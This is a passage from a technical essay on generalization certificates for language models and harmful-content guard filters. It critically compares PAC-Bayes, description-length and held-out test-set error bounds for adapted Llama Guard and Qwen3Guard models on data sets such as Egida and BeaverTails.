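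In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed bounds based on description length for language models with around 100 million parameters. They trained a small adaptor, rounded its numbers and counted the bits of the compressed result. Their main bound limits next-token loss, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. Because this loss has no upper limit, they mixed the model's probabilities with a small share of a uniform distribution, which keeps $p$ above a fixed minimum.

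An upper bound on next-token loss limits classification error only if the loss is measured on the label itself. When a binary classifier is wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, which is a loss of at least one bit. The error rate is therefore at most the average label loss in bits, and a loss bound above one bit does not limit the error rate.

The ceilings for language models are far above that. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bounds next-token loss by counting the features that a model uses internally. For GPT-2, the ceiling is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of about 7.4. For Gemma-2B, the ceiling is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of about 6.4. Since both models were fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality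 alone would put the ceiling less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is tighter, and defend theirs as an explanation of why the models generalise.

### Certificates for classification error

Most of the recent certificates for the error rates of large networks come from training very little of the network. They assume that the pretrained model was fixed before the sample was drawn, which is false if its training text included the labelled examples.

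Madras and colleagues searched for an instruction to make the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in ETHOS, a public set of online comments. Each instruction's weight $P(f)$ was the probability that a language model gave to its wording, either with no context or after a short text mentioning hate-speech detection. The table gives upper bounds on the error rate at 90% confidence, recalculated as if every instruction had been tested on 160 examples.

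| Instruction | Context | $\ln(1/P(f))$ | Training error | Ceiling | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | none | 39.6 | 0.200 | 0.818 | 0.145 |
| The same | hate speech | 26.9 | 0.175 | 0.644 | 0.145 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | none | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.734 | 0.149 |
| "Is this hate speech?" | hate speech | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.468 | 0.112 |
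| A 30-word definition | hate speech | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.953 | 0.141 |

The 30-word definition came from a search for accuracy alone. It has the lowest training error but the highest error bound, and it did no better on the test than the shorter instructions, whose test errors differ from one another by no more than chance would explain. The best bound, 0.468, is still vacuous, because a filter that always answers "no" would have an error of about 0.43, the share of ETHOS comments that are hateful. The simple description-length formula gives a tighter bound of 0.38, using a training error of 0.131, a $\ln(1/P(f))$ of 17.4 and 160 examples.

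Kim and colleagues trained only the proportions in which to mix the weights of existing models. They merged versions of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 100 examples for each of 15 reasoning tasks. The certified upper bounds on the error rate of a randomised classifier ranged from 0.357 to 0.918, and three were below 0.5. The task with the lowest bound had a test error of 0.239.

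Learning the proportions added little to the penalty in these certificates. By the square-root formula, the penalty was 0.205 for unmodified Mistral-7B, because there were only 100 examples, and between 0.205 and 0.254 for the merged models. In tests on images, a few thousand examples brought the penalty down to about 0.05.

Much larger samples allow longer descriptions. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certified versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a large adaptor by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then trained a tiny adaptor to imitate the result and rounded its numbers to five levels. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final description, so the search that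 produced it does not loosen the bound.

The bound sets a lower limit on task accuracy, and so an upper limit on the error rate. At 95% confidence, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. The training sets held between 438,908 and 2.5 million problems. For mathematics, a penalty of 0.07 with 456,285 problems corresponds to a description of roughly 800 bytes. An ordinary adaptor on the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

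Zhu and colleagues also addressed filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Such a filter picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. They treated the random numbers as part of the example, which makes the answer a fixed function of the question and those numbers, so the usual proof applies.

### Certifying a network through a simpler one

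Bazinet and colleagues certify a network $f$ without changing it, by comparing it with a simpler surrogate $g$ that has its own certificate. Wherever $f$ errs, either $g$ errs too or the two disagree, so

$$R(f) \leq R(g) + \Pr[f(x) \neq g(x)]$$

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR10, the upper bound on the error was 35.1% with a compressed surrogate and 28.1% with a randomised one. The method is loose because an example that the surrogate $g$ gets wrong and the classifier $f$ gets right counts twice, once as an error of $g$ and once as a disagreement. If $f$ is perfect, the sum of the error of $g$ and the disagreement is twice the error of $g$.

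Compression also contributed less than the method's name suggests. The compressed surrogate had already trained on half of the available images before the certified stage began. The adaptor it learned during that stage was about 30 bytes and improved it only marginally, if at all. The certificate is therefore close to a test of a finished network on images it had not seen.

The comparison is more useful for replacing a filter with a compressed copy. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues put an upper bound of about 2% on how often the model disagrees with a copy stored at 4 bits per weight, so the copy's error rate can exceed the original's by at most that much. For the same two models, they also bounded the Huber loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. These bounds, which are not error rates, were 0.059 and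 0.152 on a scale that ends at 0.18.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports ceilings on the error rates of 30 image classifiers as their developers released them. One network with a test error of 20.3% has a ceiling of 30.0%. These ceilings cannot be valid as stated. The method divides the space of images into regions and adds to the training error an amount that depends on the regions but not on the network. With the most favourable division, this amount is 26.5 percentage points for every network.

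A lookup table that stored all 1.28 million training labels and gave wrong answers elsewhere would thus get an error bound of 26.5%, although it would misclassify almost every new image. The proof treats the network as fixed while averaging over samples, which is valid only if the network did not learn from the sample. For such a network, Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a penalty of about 0.1 percentage points.

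### Soft preferences or hard restrictions

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2024 paper on language models, recommends combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple solutions that fit the data, rather than restricting the class. Real data may have structure that a small class cannot represent, while a soft preference still allows complicated solutions when the data require them. For example, a high-degree polynomial with stronger penalties on the higher powers can closely follow a simple curve, but it can also follow a complicated one if necessary. Wilson relies on description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds because their penalties do not grow with the size of the class.

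The filter with ten policy questions shows how strong this argument is. The developer allowed only monotone rules because of a false belief, and got a certificate of at least 0.115. Suppose the developer had instead split the total weight equally between the monotone rules and all rules. Each rule's description would be one bit longer, which would change every penalty by less than 0.001. If the belief were true, the certificate would be practically the same as under the restriction. Since the belief is false, training could choose a non-monotone rule and get the unrestricted class's certificate of 0.111.

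Excluding rules barely improves the certificate for a developer who can enumerate them. But the weights must add up to at most 1, so a low penalty for some rules means a high one for most others. The assumption about the task now lies in the choice of weights instead of the choice of class, and it can still be wrong. The bound also doesn't favour simplicity as such, because a developer could give a convoluted rule a one-bit description.

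Large networks also pose a practical obstacle, because ordinary training does not produce a network with a short description, even if one exists. The successful certificates above come from restricting training to a prompt, a few mixing proportions or a tiny adaptor. Lamb and colleagues likewise train only adaptors to certify guard models.

Kim and colleagues tested mixing models layer by layer on five image datasets. This is more flexible than using one proportion per model, but with 100 examples it gave certificates of 1.000 on all five datasets. Training the mixture to minimise the bound made the certificates informative, but raised the test error on handwritten digits from 0.113 to 0.343. When they used half of the examples to choose the prior and the other half to compute the bound, the test error on digits fell to 0.117, with a certificate of 0.309.

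With this better prior, the flexible method had a lower test error than every more restricted method on four of the five datasets, but a lower certificate on only two. This supports Wilson's view as advice for building an accurate classifier. A developer who needs the lowest certificate from a small sample may still do better with a more restricted method.

A restriction can also guarantee how a filter behaves on every input. If the filter must be monotone, for example, adding a warning sign to a blocked response never unblocks it. A preference for monotone rules makes this likely at best, and a low average error does not rule out exceptions.

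### Adding formal verification

Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly throughout a region of inputs, including points that nobody tested. Walker and Lomuscio (2024) show how such a proof could improve a risk bound in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*. If a network makes no errors in a region, and a known share of the traffic falls there, errors can come only from the rest.

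The paper's example has 100 test examples, a measured error of 5% and a verified region that covers 21% of the traffic. This region halves the permitted probability of a false certificate, from 5% to about 2.5%. The paper says it also halves the bound, but the paper's formula lowers the penalty only from 0.122 to about 0.11.

The work is purely theoretical so far. A developer would have to choose the region independently of the test examples and use further examples to estimate its share of the traffic. For harmful-content filters, finding a region that passes verification may be harder, since all three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues examined failed.

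In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) verify the training procedure instead of the finished classifier. Their software calculates a range for each weight that is guaranteed to contain its trained value even if up to $k$ training examples were replaced with any others. If the loss hardly varies within those ranges, no single example had much influence, so the classifier cannot have relied on memorising individual examples.

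The paper tests its bounds on linear and similar small classifiers that detect hate speech from the internal activations of three frozen language models. The bounds were much tighter than earlier ones that are also provably correct, but they loosen as networks get deeper or training gets longer. They limit the average gap between training loss and true loss across all the samples the developer might have drawn. The loss is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct label. A developer would need a further argument to cap the error rate of one particular filter. For the classifier actually trained, the paper only sketches a looser bound.

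## Certificates computed for real guard models

Lamb and colleagues certified adapted versions of five publicly downloadable guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion. They adapted each model to four public data sets and computed a description-length bound on the error rate of each adapted model. They used each training set both to train the adapted model and to compute its bound.

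- Egida has 792 training examples, which are replies from ten chatbots to prompts designed to get past their safety training.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,344, all of them user prompts without a reply.
- Aegis 2.0 has 28,984, some of them prompts alone and some prompts with a reply.
- BeaverTails has 300,567, with replies from one small chatbot, Alpaca-7B.

### From a trained adaptor to a certificate

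A guard model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. The most widely used adaptor, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds to each matrix the product of two much thinner trained matrices. A smaller variant, LoRA-XS, trains only a two-by-two or four-by-four table of numbers for each matrix, to adjust that matrix along its strongest directions.

LoRA-GT, the smallest adaptor in the study, applies one, two or four random adjustments to each matrix and trains only their strengths, which all the matrices in a layer share. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so training with one adjustment per matrix sets only 32 numbers. The model's original 8 billion parameters stay as Meta released them.

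The certificate takes five steps:

1. Train the adaptor in the ordinary way on the labelled examples.
2. Round each trained number to 2 or 4 bits.
3. Write the rounded numbers as a string of bits, together with anything else that depends on the training run and is needed to rebuild the filter, such as the random seed. Compress the string if that makes it shorter.
4. Count the bits. Add a code for the length of the string and up to 5 bits to record which of the settings tried gave the best certificate.
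5. Run the rounded filter on the whole training sample, then put its error rate and the bit count into a PAC-Bayes bound at 95% confidence.

The bound covers the one rounded filter the developer would deploy, so the developer doesn't have to draw a new classifier for each example. Lamb and colleagues use a version that gives the same values as the Langford-Seeger inequality, which are on average about 1.5 percentage points lower than those from the simpler square-root formulas.

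In a very small adaptor, recording how the numbers were rounded can take more bits than the numbers themselves. Rounding to 2 bits leaves each number three possible values, $-s$, 0 and $s$, where the scale $s$ is a 16-bit number. With a separate scale for each of the 32 layers, the scales take 512 bits and the trained numbers take 64, or 576 in total. LoRA-GT uses one scale for all the layers, so the total falls to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

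The seed, the length code and the other extras increase the description from 80 bits to about 100. If a filter with this description gets 18% of the 792 Egida examples wrong, the upper bound on its true risk is 38%. With a separate scale for each layer, the description would take about 600 bits and the bound would rise to 68%.

The same 100-bit filter with the same training error would have a ceiling of 33% with 1,344 examples, 21% with 28,984 and 19% with 300,567.

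Rounding also changes how the filter behaves. A scale big enough for the largest trained number rounds every number less than a third that size to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore try smaller scales and keep the one that distorts the trained numbers least. Across 60 adaptors, rounding to 2 bits raised training-sample error by an average of 12.5 percentage points without this search and 6.5 points with it. Rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.4 points.

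Rounding 32 numbers to 4 bits instead of 2 adds 64 bits to the description. In the example above, that would raise the ceiling by about 6 points with 792 examples but about 0.2 points with 300,567. The study's averages fit this arithmetic, with 2 bits giving lower certificates on the two small data sets and 4 bits giving lower ones on the two large data sets.

### Certificates and test errors

Ordinary LoRA's certificates were all vacuous, including those on BeaverTails, where its adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Listing the correct labels of all 300,567 training examples would take only 300,567 bits, so the bound cannot rule out that such an adaptor has memorised the sample. Even with no training errors, a description of 0.8 million bits gives an error ceiling of about 85%.

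The table shows the results for Llama Guard 3 8B. The test errors come from separate examples. The certificate for ordinary LoRA was 1.000 on all four data sets.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.112 | 0.143 | 0.382 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.259 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.106 | 0.176 | 0.235 |
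| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The adaptors in the LoRA-GT columns differ in size. The best certificate came from an adaptor with 32 numbers of 2 bits each on the two small data sets, and from one with 128 numbers of 4 bits each on the two large ones.

Across all five models, LoRA-GT's certificates ranged from 0.360 to 0.395 on Egida and from 0.169 to 0.226 on BeaverTails. They were 19 to 24 percentage points above the test error on Egida and 0.6 to 1.8 points above it on BeaverTails. With 300,000 examples and a description of a few hundred bits, the bound's penalty on BeaverTails is almost zero, so the certificates there are high mainly because the models make many mistakes.

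Some of those mistakes come from using the small adaptor. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points above that of ordinary LoRA. The gap was larger on the other data sets, at 3.1 to 9.2 points on Egida, 3.6 to 9.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 2.8 to 16.4 on Aegis 2.0, though Lamb and colleagues call the loss generally slight. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on Egida, the error was 8.7% with ordinary LoRA and 17.3% with LoRA-GT.

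This comparison is inexact, partly because the study reports ordinary LoRA at the setting with the lowest test error, which slightly favors it. The Egida test set also has only 196 examples, so the difference for Llama Guard 3 8B in the table is six mistakes. Most of the accuracy loss appeared before rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters.

The best adaptor size depends on the sample, as the results for LoRA-XS show. LoRA-XS has a description of a few thousand bits. Its certificates were between 0.961 and 0.996 on Egida, and between 0.213 and 0.243 on BeaverTails. The BeaverTails certificates were only slightly above LoRA-GT's, and for Llama Guard 3 1B, LoRA-XS had a clearly lower test error there than LoRA-GT, 18.3% against 21.3%.

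The size of the adaptor affected the certificate more than the size of the guard model did. Lamb and colleagues ranked five types of adaptor by description length and by certificate, and the two rankings agreed in 39 of 40 combinations of model, data set and error measure. On BeaverTails, the certificate was 0.174 for Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.169 for the version with 8 billion. The frozen model's errors still affected the certificate. Llama Guard 3 1B had the highest test error and the highest LoRA-GT certificate on all four data sets. A sixth model, Nemotron 4B, showed the same advantage for the smallest adaptors.

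### Comparison with a constant answer

Whether these ceilings are informative depends on how much of each data set is harmful.

For Egida, the share of unsafe replies comes from human ratings in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). Five people rated 1,000 replies as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three people rating each reply. Of the 3,000 ratings, 1,044 were "unsafe". Combined with the counts of how often the raters agreed, this means that at least two of the three raters judged between 33% and 36% of the replies unsafe.

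Between 44% and 59% of the examples in the Aegis 2.0 data set are harmful, depending on how many of its 5,200 prompts with machine-written refusals are labeled unsafe. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators judged 15,012 of the other 29,048 examples unsafe, or 52%. A further 3,840 had the majority label "needs caution", which Ghosh and colleagues count as safe in their own experiments.

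| Data set | Harmful share | Error of the better constant answer | LoRA-GT certificates, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 33% to 36% | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.360 to 0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | not stated | not known | 0.258 to 0.305 |
| Aegis 2.0 | about 44% to 59% | about 0.41 to 0.50 | 0.178 to 0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 55.36% | 0.446 | 0.169 to 0.226 |

So no certificate on Egida is clearly better than always answering "harmless", which would be wrong on about a third of the replies. Lamb and colleagues call these certificates non-vacuous, which is right if the standard is an error of 100% or a coin toss, but not if the developer knows the share of harmful replies and uses this baseline instead. The certificates on Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails are informative by either standard.

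Lamb and colleagues do not report what share of the OpenAI moderation data is harmful, and neither does OpenAI in its description of the data. The lowest certificate on that set, 0.258, is informative only if the harmful share is between 26% and 74%.

Even a filter with an informative certificate can miss a lot of harmful content. If every error were a miss, a filter with the best BeaverTails certificate, 0.169, could still let through 31% of the harmful pairs. With the highest, 0.226, it could let through 41%.

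The study also certifies the Brier score, the average squared difference between the filter's predicted probability of harm and the label (0 or 1). This is useful to a developer who blocks content only above some probability. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any data. For LoRA-GT, all five certificates on Egida (0.307 to 0.337) and one of the five on OpenAI Moderation are above 0.25. Its certificates on BeaverTails lie between 0.129 and 0.160.

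### What counts as an error

Some of the certified error comes from disagreement between annotators, which we can roughly estimate from the BeaverTails agreement rate of 81.68%. Suppose this rate is the chance that two annotators give the same pair the same label. If a share $q$ of annotators would call a pair harmful, two of them disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The best single label for that pair disagrees with a share of annotators equal to the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is between half of $2q(1-q)$ and all of it. Averaged over all pairs, two annotators disagree 18.32% of the time, so even the best possible filter would disagree with between 9% and 18% of the labels.

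No filter could therefore have a valid certificate much below 9% on these labels, whatever its description length. Ordinary LoRA's test error of 14.0% to 14.6% may be close to the best possible. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on filters that follow a written policy, similarly takes the agreement rate as a sign that many of the cases are borderline, and finds that such cases help explain why its verdicts differ from the BeaverTails labels.

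Egida and Aegis 2.0 use majority votes, which remove some of this noise, but a different group of annotators could produce a different majority. Agreement was 75.48% on Egida and about 74% on Aegis 2.0. For 27 of the 1,000 Egida replies, the three raters gave three different answers. Lamb and colleagues count a reply as unsafe only if most raters labeled it unsafe, so these 27 count as harmless.

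The other two data sets have quirks of their own:

- In OpenAI Moderation, a missing category flag means that nobody knows the label for that category. Lamb and colleagues count a prompt as unsafe if any flag is positive, so a prompt whose only violation falls in an unlabelled category counts as harmless.
- In Aegis 2.0, they count a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the reply is. A chatbot that properly refuses a harmful request therefore still produces an "unsafe" example, and a filter can earn a low certificate by judging the prompt alone.

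The certificates remain valid in all these cases, but they limit only disagreement with a particular labelling rule. A developer who wants to block harmful replies and let refusals through would learn little from the Aegis 2.0 certificate.

### Repeated examples

The bound assumes that examples are drawn independently from one source. Egida nearly meets this assumption, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues selected the replies at random, 100 from each of ten chatbots. Their pool held 2,949 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in up to 20 disguised forms. The certificate applies only to that pool, so it does not cover an attacker who invents another disguise.

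BeaverTails is further from the assumption, since Ji and colleagues collected an average of 3.34 labels for each pair and several replies for each prompt. The effect on the smallest adaptors is modest. The certificate of 0.169 for Qwen3Guard 8B implies a training error of about 0.160. With the same training error, the certificate would be about 0.176 if the sample size were the 99,734 distinct pairs, and about 0.20 if it were only the 16,851 distinct prompts. Even 0.20 is less than half the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

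These figures are rough corrections because some prompts have many more labelled replies than others. If each prompt counts as one draw, the theorem bounds the error averaged over prompts, which can differ from the error averaged over labelled entries.

The same correction for prompts raises the ceiling more for larger adaptors. For Llama Guard 3 8B with an adaptor of 128 4-bit numbers, the ceiling rises from 0.200 to about 0.27.

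### Whether the frozen model had seen the sample

The frozen model must not depend on the particular examples in the sample, but Lamb and colleagues stress that it may depend on other examples of the same kind. Meta could train Llama Guard on any number of other jailbreak attempts without affecting the Egida certificate, but training it on those 792 labelled replies would invalidate the certificate.

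If a guard model had already memorised the sample, a tiny adaptor could reach a very low training error. The adaptor's description would be short because the labels were stored in the frozen weights, which the bit count leaves out. The certified error bound could then be far too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem.

Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no evidence that the models were trained on the four data sets. This is weak assurance because Meta has not released Llama Guard's training data, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. Llama Guard 3 appeared in 2024 and Egida's human labels in 2025, so Meta cannot have trained the model on those labels, although the underlying requests come from older public collections. Dates do not rule out overlap for BeaverTails, which has been public since 2023, before either family of guard models, or for Qwen3Guard, which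 is newer than all four data sets.

The instructions that the guard model receives with each example must also be independent of the sample. Lamb and colleagues allow a developer to choose the wording after looking at the data, but the description must then include that choice, and its bits count toward the description's length.

### The frozen model as prior knowledge

The bound's penalty counts only the bits of the adaptor, because Meta fixed the 8 billion weights of Llama Guard 3 8B beforehand. In PAC-Bayes terms, the prior assigns higher probability to filters whose difference from the frozen model can be described in few bits. This prior reflects the assumption that a good filter for harmful content is close to an existing one.

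With the smallest adaptors, this is nearly a hard restriction of the hypothesis class, of the sort that classical theory recommends. Thirty-two numbers with three possible values each, and one positive 16-bit scale, allow at most about $6 \times 10^{19}$ filters. A developer who had chosen this design in advance could use a bound based on that count. With 792 examples and a training error of 18%, it gives a ceiling of about 34% on the error, compared with 38% for the description-length method. The description-length method gives a higher ceiling, but it lets the developer choose among adaptors of different sizes after training.

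Limiting the class lowers the certificate a great deal. On the same frozen model and BeaverTails sample, the upper bound on error falls from 1.000 for ordinary LoRA to 0.200 for LoRA-GT. The restriction helps because the frozen model ensures that the smaller class still contains fairly good filters. Training 32 parameters on top of an untrained network would give an equally small penalty, but the training error would be near that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

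It may be better not to train at all. An unadapted guard model needs no description, so its certificate is its measured error plus a small allowance for chance. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared unadapted Llama Guard 3 8B with their raters on Egida and found average agreement of 77.67%, excluding "uncertain" ratings. If the model's error against the majority labels is also about 22%, its certificate from 792 examples would be about 27%, well below the 38% for the adapted version. The adapted filter is probably more accurate, with a test error of 14.3%, but with 792 examples the penalty for its description of about 100 bits exceeds the gain in accuracy. With 300,000 examples, that penalty is under one percentage point, and almost any real improvement would lower the certificate.

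This prior knowledge differs from a restriction a person could state, such as allowing only monotone rules. A doctor could object to that restriction on the grounds that a description of overdose symptoms makes a message about drug doses safer, and the developer could then drop it before collecting any data.

Nobody can examine the knowledge in a guard model in this way. The corresponding claim is that some combination of 32 random adjustments to Llama Guard 3 8B will label the examples well. An expert on drugs or terrorism can judge that claim only by running the model, and the adjustments have no stated meaning. If Meta's training data lacked examples of a dialect or a type of fraud, for instance, the adapted filter may have the same gap. The certificate would include the resulting mistakes in the average without showing where they occur.

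A written rule is also easier to check for independence, because people can read it and see that it contains no labels from the sample, which they cannot do with a guard model's weights.

### Other computed certificates

Computed certificates of this kind seem to be very rare for harmful-content classifiers. The closest work is by Madras and colleagues, on hate-speech prompts. Their best risk bound, 0.468, was still vacuous.

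Part of the filter's prior knowledge is readable. The trained part of the filter is a sentence such as "Is this hate speech?", and a plain statement of the task makes such sentences probable. A person can read the sentence and the task statement and object to either. The language model that assigns the probabilities and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the network that applies the sentence, are both as opaque as any guard model.

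Madras and colleagues also tried a more elaborate text, which asks for a decision tree that grades hate speech by slurs, context and target. It led to the lowest test error in their comparison, 0.104, but a higher error bound, 0.587 when recalculated for 160 examples. An automatic search had produced this text from instructions that did well in an earlier run on the same task. The bound is therefore valid only if the earlier run used different examples, because even a readable prior can depend on the sample.

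*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, has a section called "The Safety Certificate" that gives informative PAC-Bayes bounds for Llama-2 models adapted by LoRA. The bounds apply to the loss in predicting the next piece of text, so despite the section's title, they do not limit how often a classifier mislabels harmful content.

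## Testing on data kept back from training

Lamb and colleagues' certificates for adapted guard models include a penalty for the length of the adaptor's description, because the same examples are used for both training and certification. A developer can drop that penalty by certifying the filter on labelled examples kept out of training. Those examples did not influence the filter, so its errors on them are like tosses of a biased coin, however many weights the filter has.

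### The test-set bound

Suppose a filter with true risk $R$ labels $n$ held-out examples. The probability that it makes at most $k$ errors is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i}$$

The probability of $k$ or fewer errors falls as the true risk $R$ rises. After counting $k$ errors, the developer finds the value of $R$ at which this probability equals $\delta$ and uses it as the certificate. If the true risk were any higher, a count as low as $k$ would have had a probability below $\delta$. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the test set bound.

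The calculation does not use the filter's VC dimension, description length or training method. It uses exact binomial probabilities, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily loose bound at low error rates.

A developer can apply the bound to one kind of error at a time. If all the test examples are harmful, every error is a miss and $R$ is the miss rate. The table gives upper bounds on the miss rate at 95% confidence after a test on 1,000 harmful examples.

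| Misses | Measured miss rate | Exact ceiling | Hoeffding's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 5% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 11.7% | 13.9% |

With no misses, the exact ceiling is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A ceiling of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmful examples without a miss, and a ceiling of one in a million requires about three million. With one miss, the 0.1% ceiling requires about 4,700 examples, and with five misses it requires about 10,500.

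A filter's true miss rate has to be well below the ceiling for it to pass such a test reliably. If the rate is 0.05%, half the ceiling, the filter has only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 harmful examples.

The labels also have to be nearly perfect. If three of the 3,000 "harmful" examples are really harmless, a filter that correctly lets them through is scored as missing three, and the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.26%. Labels like those in BeaverTails, on which annotators disagree 18% of the time, cannot support a ceiling near 0.1%.

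### Held-out certificates for the same guard models

Lamb and colleagues report their adapted filters' errors on separate test examples, and these errors are enough to calculate held-out certificates for the filters. The table shows the results for Llama Guard 3 8B on Egida, the smallest data set.

| Adaptor | Certificate from 792 training examples | Errors on 196 test examples | Certificate from the test examples |
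|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GT | 0.382 | 28 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.000 | 22 | 0.16 |

Lamb and colleagues report the best of six settings on the test set, and allowing for this raises the figure for ordinary LoRA to about 0.18. Always answering "harmless" has an error of about a third. Both held-out certificates are well below that, unlike the training-data certificates on Egida.

The same holds for BeaverTails, the largest data set. Ordinary LoRA on this model had a test error of 14.0% and a vacuous certificate. BeaverTails has 33,396 labelled entries outside the training set. If Lamb and colleagues tested on all of them, the held-out certificate is about 14.5%, or about 15% if several labels for one pair count as a single draw. The lowest certificate they computed from the training data was 16.9%, for a different model with a tiny adaptor. The held-out figures assume that no pair has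 labels in both the training and held-out data, since a filter could have memorised such a pair.

A developer who tests on held-out examples no longer needs prior knowledge to restrict the hypothesis class and keep the penalty low. A restriction is then worth having only if it makes the filter more accurate or its behaviour more predictable. In the earlier example with ten policy questions, the VC certificates gave the monotone filter a lower ceiling, although the unrestricted one had a much lower true risk on average. A test on 1,000 held-out responses would rank them correctly. If the monotone filter made 60 errors and the unrestricted one made 13, their ceilings would be 7.4% and 2.1%.

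### The cost of keeping examples back

The 196 Egida test examples were in addition to the 792 used for training. A developer who has only 792 examples must hold some back for testing, which leaves fewer for training. The main practical argument for certificates computed from training data is that they let the developer train on all 792.

Lamb and colleagues measured the trade-off by keeping back between 0.1% and 50% of each training set. They compared the error ceilings computed from this held-out data with PAC-Bayes certificates computed from the full training set.

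| Data set | Training examples | Largest advantage of the training-data certificate | Share kept back at which the held-out ceiling becomes lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.27 | about 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.24 | about 10% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | not stated | about 1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | at most 0.03 | not stated; always within 0.03 |

The training-data certificates have a large advantage only when the test set is tiny. Ten per cent of Egida is 79 examples, and 1% of Aegis 2.0 is about 290. Lamb and colleagues describe 10% as a substantial share of a small data set, which is fair if labels are expensive and every example improves the filter. But a developer who can afford to label 792 replies can probably afford to label 79 more.

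The comparison slightly favours the training-data method, because Lamb and colleagues calculate the held-out ceilings with a looser formula than the exact binomial bound. For 12 errors on 79 examples, their formula gives a ceiling of 27%, compared with 23% from the exact bound.

They also tested a mixed approach that uses held-out examples only to choose among nine versions of the LoRA-GT adaptor for Llama Guard 3 1B. They trained on 90% of the data and chose the version with the fewest errors on the remaining 10%. The average test error over the four data sets was 20.9%, compared with 21.7% when they chose the version with the lowest training-data certificate. On Egida, choosing by held-out errors led to a larger adaptor, which had a lower test error (16.8% instead of 20.4%) but a higher training-data certificate (0.568 instead of 0.394). So a developer who chooses filters for their low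 certificates may deploy a less accurate one, although the difference on Egida was seven mistakes on 196 examples and could be chance.

After the test, a developer may want to retrain the filter on all the examples, including the held-out ones. The retrained filter will often be better, but the certificate applies only to the filter that was tested.

### Whether a certificate has to explain anything

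Lamb and colleagues' second objection is that held-out bounds give little insight into why a filter works on new data. A held-out bound depends only on the numbers of test examples and errors, so adaptors whose descriptions differed a thousandfold in length got similar bounds when they made similar numbers of errors. The PAC-Bayes certificates, by contrast, were lower for adaptors with shorter descriptions, which Lamb and colleagues take as evidence about how an adaptor's simplicity affects generalisation.

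This objection is weak when applied to certification. If two filters make the same number of errors on fresh examples, they should have the same upper bound on their error rates, however long their descriptions are. A developer who has to state a maximum error rate needs that number to be valid and low, but doesn't need to explain why the filter achieves it.

A short description explains why a filter's error on new data stays close to its training error, but it doesn't show that the filter is accurate. Ordinary LoRA had by far the longest descriptions in the study, yet it had a lower test error than LoRA-GT for all five models on all four data sets. Anyone choosing between the two by shorter description would have picked the less accurate filter every time. The explanation is still useful for research on how networks learn, and description length might also help a developer decide what to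 train before any test data exist.

### Testing more than once

The test-set bound requires a filter that does not depend on the test examples. But developers usually test more than once, changing the filter when it performs poorly and testing it again, often on the same examples.

If the developer lists all the versions in advance, the union bound accounts for repeated testing. With 1,000 harmful examples and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.30% for one version, 0.53% for the best of ten and 0.76% for the best of a hundred.

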